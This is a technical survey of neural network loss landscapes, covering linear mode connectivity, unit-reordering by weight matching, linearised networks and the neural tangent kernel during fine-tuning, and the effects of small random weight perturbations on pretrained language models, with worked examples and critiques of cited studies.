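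Nikolich and colleagues found no barriers among SFT, RIFT, DFT and Offline GRPO, but report a sharp one between RIFT and DPO. The evidence for that barrier is weak. They give losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64 along the line, and the last is the loss of the DPO model itself. The loss also rises all the way along the line from SFT to Offline GRPO, from 2.06 to 4.93, yet they count that line as free of barriers. Whether the DPO line has a barrier therefore depends on how a barrier is defined and on the loss between the three reported points.

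The loss they used is also a poor guide to how well the DPO model works. It measures the probability of the correct final answer immediately after the question, but the DPO model writes long working first. That model had the highest loss of any endpoint but also the best accuracy of the six on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 93.5%, while the others scored 87% to 88%.

DPO ran with a tenth of the learning rate and about a fortieth of the training examples, and its task vector was about 13 times shorter than that of SFT. The line from RIFT to DPO therefore ends close to the base model, so a rise in loss along it may mainly reflect how badly the base model does on this measure.

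A right angle between task vectors doesn't imply a loss barrier between the models. When Nikolich and colleagues trained on the same objective with two random seeds, the cosine between the task vectors was between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate, yet loss rose by only 0.004 at the midpoint between the two models. They attribute the low cosines to LoRA, a method that freezes the base model and learns a small correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, one of which starts with random values. The six objectives shared these starting values, which partly explains the close agreement among SFT, RFT and RIFT.

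### Why the order of hidden units matters

Separately trained networks have no common starting point, and their hidden units are in unrelated orders. A layer with two units shows the consequences. Let each unit pass on its input if it is positive and output zero otherwise, as the common ReLU unit does. Give the first unit an incoming weight of 1 and the second an incoming weight of −1, and let both outgoing weights be 1. The network computes

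f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|

Swapping the two units changes the list of weights but not the function. Averaging the original and swapped networks makes both incoming weights (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the output is zero for every input. At a fraction α of the way along the line, the output is |1 − 2α|·|x|, which shrinks until the midpoint and then recovers. If we first swap the second network's units back, the two networks are identical and the output stays the same along the line between them.

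The same is true of any hidden layer, provided each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights when it moves. Ainsworth and colleagues put the number of possible orders at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, and at about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for a ResNet-50.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the barriers between most networks trained with SGD come from the order of their units, so that reordering the units of almost any two such networks can remove the barrier. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, Entezari's group demonstrated this only for networks with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, and their search for better orders in larger networks took days and lowered the barriers modestly. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues, 2023) proves, for the simple case of two-layer networks,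 that sufficiently wide networks trained with SGD are linearly connected with high probability.

### Weight matching, step by step

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth et al.) gives a fast way to look for a good order of units. Its weight-matching method reorders the units of network B to bring B's weights as close as possible to network A's. Reordering doesn't change the length of B's weight vector, so minimising the distance between the two weight vectors is the same as maximising their dot product.

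Finding the best order for all the layers together is computationally intractable in general, because the order of one layer affects the match of the next. The method therefore handles one layer at a time:

1. Keep the current order of units in every other layer fixed.
2. Score each possible pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B. The score is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.
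3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is the linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly.
4. Reorder the layer of B accordingly and go on to another layer, visiting the layers in random order.
5. Repeat the passes until nothing changes.

In matrix form, the scores for one layer are

S = A_in P_prev B_inᵀ + A_outᵀ P_next B_out

where the in and out matrices hold the weights entering and leaving the layer, and P_prev and P_next are the current reorderings of the layers before and after it.

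We can try this on the two-unit network. We write each unit as (incoming weight, outgoing weight), so A has units (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Let a separately trained network B have units (−0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9), which together compute 0.99|x|.

| | B's first unit | B's second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A's first unit | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| A's second unit | 2.0 | −0.2 |

Keeping B's order gives a total of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and swapping its units gives 2.0 + 2.0 = 4, so the method swaps them. The average of the two networks then computes 0.9975|x|. Without the swap, it would output 0.1x for positive inputs and zero for negative ones.

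Weight matching needs no data and took 33 seconds for a ResNet-50. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried two methods that need data. One pairs units that respond alike to the training examples. The other learns the order of the units by training to lower the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. This second method gave the lowest barriers, but it took far more computation for a fairly small advantage over weight matching.

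### Where reordering works and where it fails

On handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 networks of standard width (the number of units in each layer) still had barriers after weight matching. The barriers shrank as the networks became wider, and fell to zero for the widest ResNets. Ainsworth and colleagues describe this as the first connection without a barrier between two separately trained ResNets.

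On ImageNet, which was harder, weight matching cut the barrier between two ResNet-50 networks by 67%, and the merged network reached 51% accuracy. Plain averaging leaves almost no accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached about 76% in experiments by Frankle and colleagues. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that the network was too narrow for such varied data and that wider networks would do better.

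Matching is known to fail for networks in the early stages of training and for VGG networks trained on handwritten digits. It also fails for simple networks trained on the same digits if SGD uses too low a learning rate or Adam uses too high a one. It fails for ConvNeXt, an image classifier, because the architecture allows few reorderings. Some of these tasks are easy and the networks learn them well, so good accuracy at both ends of the line doesn't guarantee that matching will work.

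When the match is imperfect, averaging also shrinks the weights. The average of two uncorrelated weight vectors of equal length is about 0.71 times as long as either one. If every layer weakened the signal by that factor, only 3% of it would remain after ten layers. Work by Jordan and colleagues (2023), cited by Zhao and colleagues, lowers the barrier further by rescaling the signals inside the merged network.

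Some pairs can't be joined however their units are reordered. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two small networks that both perfectly classify points by whether the first coordinate is negative and the second positive. Each has two hidden layers of two units. One network checks the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its second, while the other does the reverse. Reordering works only within a layer, so it can't align the corresponding checks, and all four possible orders leave a barrier.

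The researchers set these weights by hand, so the example doesn't contradict the conjecture, which concerns networks trained with SGD. But it does show that if the conjecture is true, it depends on training as well as architecture. A failed search for a suitable order doesn't refute the conjecture either, because there are far too many orders to try them all.

### Rescaling and larger symmetries

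Reordering also leaves untouched the differences of scale behind the unlimited barriers that Zhao and colleagues proved possible. Their construction can start from any perfect ReLU network. To get the second network, multiply the weights of the next-to-last layer by a positive number c and divide those of the last layer by c. At the midpoint, the two layers have (1 + c)/2 and (1 + 1/c)/2 times their original weights. The output is therefore the correct one multiplied by

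(1 + c)(1 + 1/c)/4 = (2 + c + 1/c)/4

For c = 4 this factor is 1.56, as in the two-weight network at the beginning. For c = 100 it is 25.5, and it grows without limit as c does. Zhao and colleagues prove, under a mild extra condition, that the barrier still has no limit even if the units between these two layers are reordered. They leave open whether reordering other layers as well could lower it.

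Such extreme pairs rarely occur in practice. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SGD may reach only a small part of the set of perfect networks. In a plain ReLU network, one can also remove the difference by scaling each unit's incoming weights to length 1 and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate.

Networks that multiply two weight matrices directly have many more equivalent versions. If a layer uses the product W₂W₁, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix G. Reorderings and rescalings are special cases. The basic form of attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, multiplies its query and key matrices in this way. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) studies when attention layers compute the same function and applies this to linear mode connectivity.

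Different pairs of LoRA factors can also represent the same correction, so averaging the factors of two models can erase their fine-tuning. Suppose two models have the same correction BA, but one stores it as the factors B and A and the other as −B and −A. Averaging the products gives BA, but averaging the factors separately gives zero. Nikolich and colleagues avoided this by interpolating the products. This is the safe choice for any pair of LoRA models, because interpolating the factors follows a curved path in the weights the model uses.

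### Separately trained transformers

In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models, from different random seeds. Each had about 500,000 weights and learned to sort elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations, into two classes. All of them reached about 99% accuracy.

Konda interpolated between all 1,225 pairs at 21 values of α, without aligning the networks first. The study defines the barrier as 1 minus the lowest accuracy on the line. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.89 with a mean of 0.556, so even the best-connected pair fell to 82% accuracy somewhere on the line, and the worst fell to 11%. Guessing would give about 50%, since the two classes are almost equally common. At 11%, the interpolated network still largely separates the classes but gives most curves the wrong label.

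Every pair of networks agreed on more than 98.8% of the test curves, so these barriers don't come from different answers. Konda attributes them to reordering and rescaling, which is plausible, but without a comparison of aligned networks we don't know how much of the barriers would remain. Either way, a barrier between unaligned networks is poor evidence that they solve a task differently. The BERT result is better evidence of such a difference because those networks started from the same pretrained weights and their units already matched.

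Weight matching extends to transformers in principle, and the implementation by Ainsworth and colleagues can handle attention layers, but their published barrier tests used image classifiers with other architectures. Success with wide ResNets is therefore only weak evidence that two separately pretrained language models can be merged, especially since attention has symmetries that reordering doesn't cover.

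### Curved paths

If a straight line fails, a curved path of low loss often exists. For the two-weight network, the line from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2) has a barrier, but the curve

a = 2 × 4^(−α), b = 0.5 × 4^α

has none. Its product is 1 throughout, and it passes through (1, 1) at α = 0.5. Zhao and colleagues derive curves of this kind from known symmetries. For trained image classifiers, researchers had earlier found low-loss curves by optimising the points in between, as Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, recount.

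Yao and colleagues extended such searches to a diffusion model that generates pictures of flowers and to NanoCLIP, a small model that matches pictures with captions. For each, they trained two networks from different random seeds. They then moved a few layers of one network part of the way towards the other, rescaled the weights to restore their original spread, and trained the network until its loss was low again. Repeating these steps brought the first network close to the second through a series of low-loss points, although a few layers did not exactly reach the second network's weights.

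The method failed when it moved all the layers at once, and when plain SGD replaced the Adam optimiser in the retraining step. It takes much more computation than interpolation because it has to train the network again at every stage. The path also doesn't make the average of the two original networks usable, since the low-loss points lie off the straight line between them.

### What to do with a given pair

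Common ancestry is the first thing to check. If both networks are fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model, their units almost certainly still correspond, so their weights can be interpolated as they are. The same applies to copies of a network that separated after the early part of training. Copies that separated earlier count as separately trained networks, even if they had the same initial weights.

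Two networks with a common ancestor are likely to be joined by a straight line along which the loss stays low, and testing at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 is a quick way to check. If the loss rises, it makes sense to look for a difference in behaviour before trying to reorder units. Testing both networks on examples designed to expose shortcuts can reveal such a difference, and only networks that behave alike on these examples are suitable for averaging. For language models that write out their reasoning, the tests should cover the accuracy of complete answers as well as the loss.

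If two networks were not trained from a shared checkpoint, the first step is to align them with weight matching, which reorders the neurons of one network to match the other's. The next is to recompute any batch-normalisation statistics and measure performance along the line again. This is most likely to work for wide, fully trained image classifiers of the same architecture. If a barrier remains, an ordering learned from data may still lower it, but learning one takes more compute.

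Pairs that still have a large barrier should stay separate, though their outputs can be combined in an ensemble. If the application can run only one network, keeping the better of the two is safer than deploying an average from the middle of the line.

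## How far a first-order prediction holds

Finding a barrier requires building and testing networks all along the line. A first-order prediction replaces most of those tests with a slope measured at one network, but it works only for short moves. Two measurements at the starting point give an estimate of how short the move must be.

### The usable step length

Let F be the quantity to predict, with gradient g (its slope for each weight) and Hessian H (how those slopes change). By the second-order Taylor expansion, a step of size α along a direction d changes F by about

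α(g·d) + ½α²(dᵀHd)

Here g·d is the slope of F along the line and dᵀHd is its curvature. As a share of the slope term, the curvature term that a first-order prediction drops is

½α |dᵀHd| / |g·d|

Suppose g·d = 0.8 and dᵀHd = 0.4. The share is then 0.25α, which reaches 10% at α = 0.4. At that point the slope term is 0.32 and the curvature term is 0.032. For any share s that one is willing to tolerate, the longest usable step is

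α = 2s |g·d| / |dᵀHd|

This estimate ignores third-order and higher terms, so it is best to test the network at that α before relying on the prediction.

If g·d is zero, the formula gives a usable step of zero. For the loss of a fully trained network, g·d is nearly zero because training has removed most of the slope. In that case, it helps to predict the outputs instead and compute the loss from them. When the two-weight network moves from (1, 1) along (1, 1), the predicted output multiplier of 1 + 2α gives a loss of (2α)². At α = 0.1, this is 0.040, close to the true loss of 0.044.

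### Measuring slope and curvature without the full Hessian

The Hessian of a network with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute or store. But the formula needs only one number from it, and three evaluations of F are enough to estimate both slope and curvature. For a small step ε,

g·d ≈ [F(θ + εd) − F(θ − εd)] / 2ε

dᵀHd ≈ [F(θ + εd) − 2F(θ) + F(θ − εd)] / ε²

In the example above, a step of ε = 0.1 raises F by 0.082 in one direction and lowers it by 0.078 in the other. The formulas give a slope of 0.8 and a curvature of 0.4. The curvature estimate is sensitive to error because it depends on the small difference between the sizes of these two changes. If each value of F has an error of up to 0.001, the slope can be wrong by up to 0.01 and the curvature by up to 0.4, as much as the curvature estimate itself. A larger ε reduces these errors but increases the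 error from higher-order terms.

Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients during training, can also compute the product Hd without forming H. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that this often fails on large language models, because the fast attention code these models use typically lacks the necessary second derivatives.

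They instead find the critical step, the smallest step along a training update that brings the loss above its starting value. They double or halve a trial step until the critical step lies between two trial values, then repeatedly halve that interval. This usually takes five or six forward passes, each computing only the loss.

If the loss is exactly quadratic along the line, it returns to its starting value at the critical step, where the curvature term is as large as the slope term. The 10% point, where the curvature term is a tenth of the slope term, is at a tenth of that step. With a slope of −0.8 and a curvature of 0.4, the critical step is α = 4, so the 10% point is again α = 0.4. This shortcut only works in directions where the loss first falls and then rises.

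Kalra and colleagues found that the critical step closely tracked the prediction from slope and curvature in small image classifiers, and that the two followed similar trends in a language model. Across checkpoints of open OLMo-2 language models with up to 7 billion weights, curvature along the update kept rising during training. A step length measured at one checkpoint may therefore be too long for a later one.

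*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2026) replaces H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which takes less computation because it is built from the slopes of the outputs alone. The paper approximates this matrix for each layer with two small matrices. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, these have about 1.2 million entries in total, while the full matrix has 348 billion. The Gauss–Newton matrix can help predict the loss, but it leaves out the curvature of the outputs, so it can't be used to find where they stop changing linearly.

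### The linearised network

Applying the first-order prediction to every output gives a linearised network. Around starting weights θ₀, it computes

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The linearised network's output is a linear function of the weights, but it can still be a complicated function of the input x. Linearising the two-weight network a·b·x around (a, b) = (1, 1) gives (a + b − 1)x. This differs from the original by (a − 1)(b − 1)x, which is small as long as at least one weight stays close to 1.

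For a given line, the linearised network takes little compute to run. One evaluates the network at θ₀ and at θ₀ + εd, divides the difference in outputs by ε to get the slope of each output, and multiplies the slope by α to predict the change in output. The result doesn't depend on how training found the direction d.

The linearised network also gives a simple account of training. Suppose SGD takes one step on a training example x′. It shifts the weights along the gradient of the output for x′, and this changes the output for another input x in proportion to

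K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

This inner product is the neural tangent kernel, usually computed as a matrix with a row and a column for each example. A large entry means training on one of its two examples strongly affects the output for the other. In the two-weight network, the kernel is (a² + b²)xx′, so its entries are four times as large at weights (2, 2) as at (1, 1).

If the gradients stay fixed during training, so does the kernel. Training the network is then equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of the kernel values between that input and each training example. Researchers call this the kernel regime or lazy regime. In the opposite case, feature learning, the gradients change as the network develops new internal signals.

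### Why very wide networks stay close to their linearisation

Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays fixed during training if the random initial weights have a suitable scale. A sum of m copies of the two-weight network shows why:

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₘbₘ)x / √m

Suppose every weight starts at 1 or −1. To change the output multiplier by 1 according to the first-order prediction, each weight has to move by 0.5/√m along the gradient. The prediction leaves out the products of these changes, which add up to at most 0.25/√m. For a single copy starting at (1, 1), the prediction is 2 and the true value is 1.5² = 2.25, so the error is 0.25. With 10,000 copies, each weight moves by 0.005 and the error is at most 0.0025. Together these small moves still change the multiplier by about 1, but each one barely affects how sensitive the output is to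 the other weights.

Width alone doesn't make the first-order prediction accurate. If we divide the sum over m copies by m instead of √m, each weight has to move by 0.5 however large m is, and the error can remain 0.25. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains more generally that scaling, initial weights and learning rate together determine whether even an infinitely wide network stays in the kernel regime.

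Real networks have finite width, and developers often train them with large learning rates. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports experiments in which large learning rates changed the kernel so that its leading directions matched the target outputs better. In a two-layer network, the match usually improved fastest while the curvature of the loss was falling.

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so the proof for random initial weights doesn't apply to it directly. A similar result is still plausible, because a pretrained model that already does a task fairly well needs only a small change to do it better.

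### Early tests on fine-tuned language models

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this idea for very wide networks and tested it on RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million weights. They fine-tuned the model on 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class, and repeated each test on five random samples of the data.

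Each task was presented as a sentence with a missing word. To classify a film review, for instance, the model might have to complete "It was" with "great" or "terrible". Pretraining had already taught the model to fill in missing words, so the theorem predicts kernel behaviour if the prompt suits the task.

The tests used three criteria. Kernel regression had to reach at least 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. The linearised network, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The average relative change in the kernel entries during fine-tuning had to be less than 2.0. These thresholds, which Malladi and colleagues chose by hand, are lenient, since a linearised network can miss nearly half of the improvement and still pass.

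Kernel regression performed about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 tasks consistently met all the criteria. Five tasks consistently failed to show kernel behaviour. The table compares these five with SST-2, which passed, using SGD and 64 examples per class.

| Task | What the model decides | Fine-tuning accuracy (%) | Kernel regression accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive | 89.7 | 89.2 |
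| MPQA | whether a short phrase is positive | 84.8 | 81.2 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence implies another | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| SNLI | whether one sentence implies another | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| TREC | what type of answer a question needs | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures to unsuitable prompts. The TREC prompt was only a colon, and inserting "Maybe" between the two sentences of an MNLI or SNLI example often made them ungrammatical. The MPQA prompt was meant to follow a full sentence, but many examples were only one or two words long. This explanation fits the theorem, though the researchers still call the behaviour of the sentence-pair tasks a mystery.

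A good kernel regression score is weak evidence for a linear prediction. On QNLI with 64 examples, kernel regression reached 92% of the fine-tuning score, yet the linearised version of the fine-tuned network generally recovered less than half of fine-tuning's improvement. Kernel regression finds its own solution from the pretrained gradients, which may differ from the one fine-tuning reached.

Kernel regression solved AG News, a task of sorting news by topic, but fine-tuning on it with the Adam optimiser left the kernel regime. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have kept the network in that regime, while the rate that gave the best score was larger and led to more complex behaviour.

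### Keeping the fine-tuned model close

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to keep fine-tuning in the linear regime by adding a penalty to the loss:

½λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The penalty pulls the weights back towards the pretrained ones, more strongly for larger λ. It applies only where moving back wouldn't, to first order, raise the training loss, so that it doesn't slow useful learning.

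For squared loss and a constant λ, the weights provably stay within 2Lr/λ of θ₀, where L is the maximum rate at which the outputs change with the weights and r is the pretrained model's initial error. The bound on the difference between the outputs of the true and linearised models is much weaker, since it grows with training time and doesn't approach zero as λ increases.

The main experiments again used RoBERTa-base, this time with LoRA, on four datasets. The researchers compared values of λ on two of them, SST-2 and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). In the table, "distance" is how far the weights moved and "gap" is the difference between the outputs of the true and linearised models.

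| λ | CoLA distance | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy (%) | SST-2 distance | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

On CoLA, raising the penalty strength λ from 0 to 10 reduced the distance the weights moved by 64% and the gap by 24%, with almost no change in accuracy. On SST-2, the weights moved furthest without the penalty, but the gap was smaller there than at λ = 0.1 or λ = 1. Distance therefore does not reliably indicate how well a linear prediction works, even for one model and one task.

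At λ = 50, accuracy on SST-2 had fallen by more than 2 points, yet the two models' predicted probabilities still differed by a KL divergence of 0.32. If this is an average per example in natural-log units, it is as large as the divergence between a probability of 90% and one of 53%. These results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The strongest penalties brought the two models closer, but the linearised model was still a rough approximation.

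By the paper's definition, the linearised model is trained separately and has its own weights. Part of the gap may therefore come from the two models ending at different points in weight space, so the gap isn't quite the error of a first-order prediction.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis covers only fine-tuning with the penalty. They acknowledge too that their theory assumes squared loss and plain gradient descent, while their experiments used cross-entropy loss and the AdamW optimiser. In added tests on GPT-2 and OPT-125M, two small text-generating models, they measured how well the initial kernel predicts accuracy but did not measure the gap.

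### Linear features between two networks

A linearised network relies on the slopes at one point. Layerwise linear feature connectivity, which Zhou and colleagues introduced, concerns the whole line between two trained networks. Let f⁽ˡ⁾ be the internal signals, or features, of layer l. The property requires that, for every layer and every α between 0 and 1,

c f⁽ˡ⁾(θ(α)) = (1 − α) f⁽ˡ⁾(θ_A) + α f⁽ˡ⁾(θ_B)

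for some positive number c. In other words, interpolating the weights has the same effect as interpolating the features, apart from their overall size.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on pairs of image classifiers at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Some pairs started as copies of one partly trained network, and others were separately trained networks with aligned units. For each test image, they measured the cosine between the interpolated network's features and the interpolated features of the two original networks. It was close to 1 across layers and architectures. The original networks' features were less similar to each other, so their similarity alone doesn't explain the result.

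They also proved that two conditions are enough to produce the property. One is that a ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, must give the same result whether two inputs are averaged before or after passing through it. This is true if both inputs have the same sign: inputs of 2 and 4 average to 3, and so do their outputs. It fails for inputs of 2 and −2, which average to 0 and so give an output of 0, while their separate outputs, 2 and 0, average to 1.

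The other condition concerns the weight matrices. If W_A and W_B are the two networks' matrices for a layer and H_A and H_B are the features entering it, then multiplying the interpolated matrix by the interpolated features gives

(1 − α)W_A H_A + αW_B H_B − α(1 − α)(W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B)

The result differs from exact interpolation only by the last term, so the condition for exactness is (W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B) = 0. The same kind of product of two changes causes the error in the two-weight network. Between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), the differences are 1.5 and −1.5, so the formula gives the same output multiplier as before, 1 + 2.25α(1 − α).

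The product of the weight difference and the feature difference can be zero even when both differences are large. This happens when the change in the weights has no effect on the part of the features that differs between the networks. Zhou and colleagues found that this condition nearly held in linearly connected networks, even though both weights and features often differed considerably. Features can therefore change almost linearly along the line between two networks that are too far apart for a general argument about small steps to apply.

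A low barrier only describes the loss or accuracy on the line. Linear features explain how the interpolated network gets its answers, and they also limit its error. If each network misclassifies at most 5% of a test set and the final outputs are linearly connected, no network between them misclassifies more than 10%. This is because a mixture of two outputs that both favour the right class also favours that class, so the interpolated network can only misclassify images that at least one of the two networks got wrong.

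Because the definition allows a scaling factor c, meeting it doesn't show that the outputs are the predicted size. In the two-weight network, the midpoint output of 1.5625x meets the definition with c = 0.64, although it is 56% too large. Such a change in scale doesn't affect which class a classifier picks, but it does affect its probabilities and loss. In the experiments, c was mostly close to 1, but they mainly covered image classification and didn't test points beyond either network, so they give little support for extrapolation.

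### Small changes and new features

Researchers disagree about how much of fine-tuning happens in the lazy regime. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that RLVR mostly stays in this regime. They report that a linearised version of the base model often approximates the trained model well, and that the model's internal features change very little during training. A nearly fixed kernel may also help explain why the weights follow nearly straight paths during RLVR.

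In their account, this regularity has a drawback, because a model that keeps its old features improves most on problems it can already often solve. To study this under controlled conditions, they pretrained a classifier on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct answer. The more uneven the pretraining data, the fewer weights changed during reinforcement learning and the longer the model took to learn the rare digits. The kernel at the start of reinforcement learning also matched the labels of the rare digits less well.

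Training on the rare digits helped at first, but the model later began to forget the common ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that long training on hard problems similarly moves language models away from their original features. If so, linear predictions should work better for training runs that mainly sharpen existing abilities than for those that teach new ones.

Other evidence supports this less directly. When Kalra and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved more with steps large enough to raise the loss on the pretraining data, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, were better with smaller steps. This suggests that some gains need a larger departure from the original model, though a rise in pretraining loss doesn't prove that the outputs changed non-linearly. Zheng and Proutiere base their method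 on a linearised network but warn that even small weight changes in a large language model can cause large differences in loss.

Small changes in the weights therefore make linearity more likely but don't establish it. To find out whether the network learned new features, one can compare its kernel before and after training, using the same small set of inputs. A common measure is

D = 1 − ⟨K₀, K₁⟩ / (‖K₀‖‖K₁‖)

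where ⟨K₀, K₁⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two kernels and adds up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. D is zero if the kernels are proportional to each other. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes the cosine in this formula as one way to separate lazy training from feature learning. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites measurements of D as evidence against lazy training in networks that begin to generalise long after fitting their training data, since their kernels had already changed before that point.

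D doesn't measure changes in the kernel's overall size. When the two-weight network moves from (1, 1) to (2, 2), every kernel entry quadruples, but D stays at zero. The ratio ‖K₁‖/‖K₀‖ is therefore worth reporting as well.

Someone who wants to use a particular line also needs the error of the prediction as a fraction of the true change in the outputs. For an endpoint θ₁, this is

E = ‖f(θ₁) − f_lin(θ₁)‖ / ‖f(θ₁) − f(θ₀)‖

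measured on inputs that played no part in the training. For the move from (1, 1) to (2, 2), E is one third. If only a moves from 1 to 2, the output changes exactly linearly and E is zero, although the kernel entries grow by a factor of 2.5. A changed kernel thus doesn't rule out a good prediction along one line, and E should decide whether to trust it.

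## What small random moves do to a pretrained language model

Moving a large language model's weights a short distance in a random direction often raises its score on a task, and researchers disagree about why. The improvement is surprising because a random direction, unlike most of the lines considered so far, does not lead towards another trained network, so a move along it might be expected to do nothing or cause damage.

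A random move takes the weights from θ to θ + σε, where σ is the noise scale and ε contains one random number per weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a network with d weights, the move has a length of about σ√d. At σ = 0.005, a model with 7 billion weights moves about 418 units in weight space, although a typical weight changes by only about 0.005. The model also moves only about 0.005 units along any one direction chosen in advance.

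### How often a random move helps

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made moves of this size from Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They define the solution density as the probability that a random move raises the score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Gan and Isola made 500 random moves from each model. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the share of moves that matched or beat the original model rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share that beat the original by a larger margin, such as 5%, also grew with model size. They conclude that a thicket of good solutions surrounds large pretrained models.

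The Taylor expansion gives a baseline for these shares. Suppose the score has slope g, and let c be the average contribution of curvature to the change in score. The slope term σ(g·ε) is then normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ‖g‖. If we treat the curvature term as constant, because it adds up over so many directions, the density is

δ(m) ≈ Φ((c − m) / (σ‖g‖))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. Without curvature, c is zero and δ(0) is one half. Half of all small moves improve any smooth score that has a slope, because each improving move has an opposite that makes the score worse. The 60% and 64% for the largest model are therefore not far above what one would expect without any special structure, especially since they include ties. The near-zero shares for the smallest model show that σ = 0.005 is far outside its linear range.

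Much of the growth in density could thus come from larger models tolerating the same noise better. Better tolerance could also affect the density at larger margins. If the slope term has a standard deviation of 3 points and curvature lowers the score by 3 points on average, only 0.4% of moves gain 5 points or more. With the same slope term and no drop from curvature, 4.8% do. Repeating the measurement at smaller σ would help separate better tolerance from a steeper slope, because the curvature term shrinks faster than the slope term.

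### Do the moves produce specialists?

Gan and Isola also asked whether the same moves help on every task. They scored 500 moves on seven tasks covering mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and ranked the moves separately for each task. Their measure of specialisation, spectral discordance, is 1 minus the correlation between two tasks' rankings, averaged over pairs of tasks. It is 0 if the rankings are identical for all tasks and 1 if they are unrelated on average. Spectral discordance increased with model size.

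If the scores change linearly, the correlation between two tasks is the cosine of the angle between their slopes in weight space. A discordance near 1 then means that the slopes are nearly at right angles on average, so a move that is excellent for one task is typically average for the others. Gan and Isola make the stronger claim that such moves tend to hurt performance on other tasks. If that were the general pattern, the correlations would be negative and the discordance would be between 1 and its maximum for seven tasks, about 1.17. Sampling error also weakens the measured correlations, so some of the apparent specialisation may be noise.

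A much smaller experiment suggests that useful variety might come from training on varied data. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to predict the next value of a curve, then applied 1,000 random moves to its weights and tested each resulting network on a straight line. After training on several types of curve, different moves made the network continue the line in different ways, some of them correct. In an untrained network, small moves had almost no visible effect. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted the test line almost perfectly, so random moves could hardly improve it.

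### Choosing the best moves and taking a vote

Gan and Isola turned these observations into a method called RandOpt:

1. Make N random moves from the pretrained weights, with σ set to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score each resulting model on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best K models.
4. Run all K models on each new question and choose the most common answer.

The main experiments used N = 5,000 and K = 50. RandOpt never computes a gradient, and all the candidates can run at the same time. On 200 GPUs, a smaller search with N = 2,000 took 3.2 minutes and brought OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, to 70% on Countdown.

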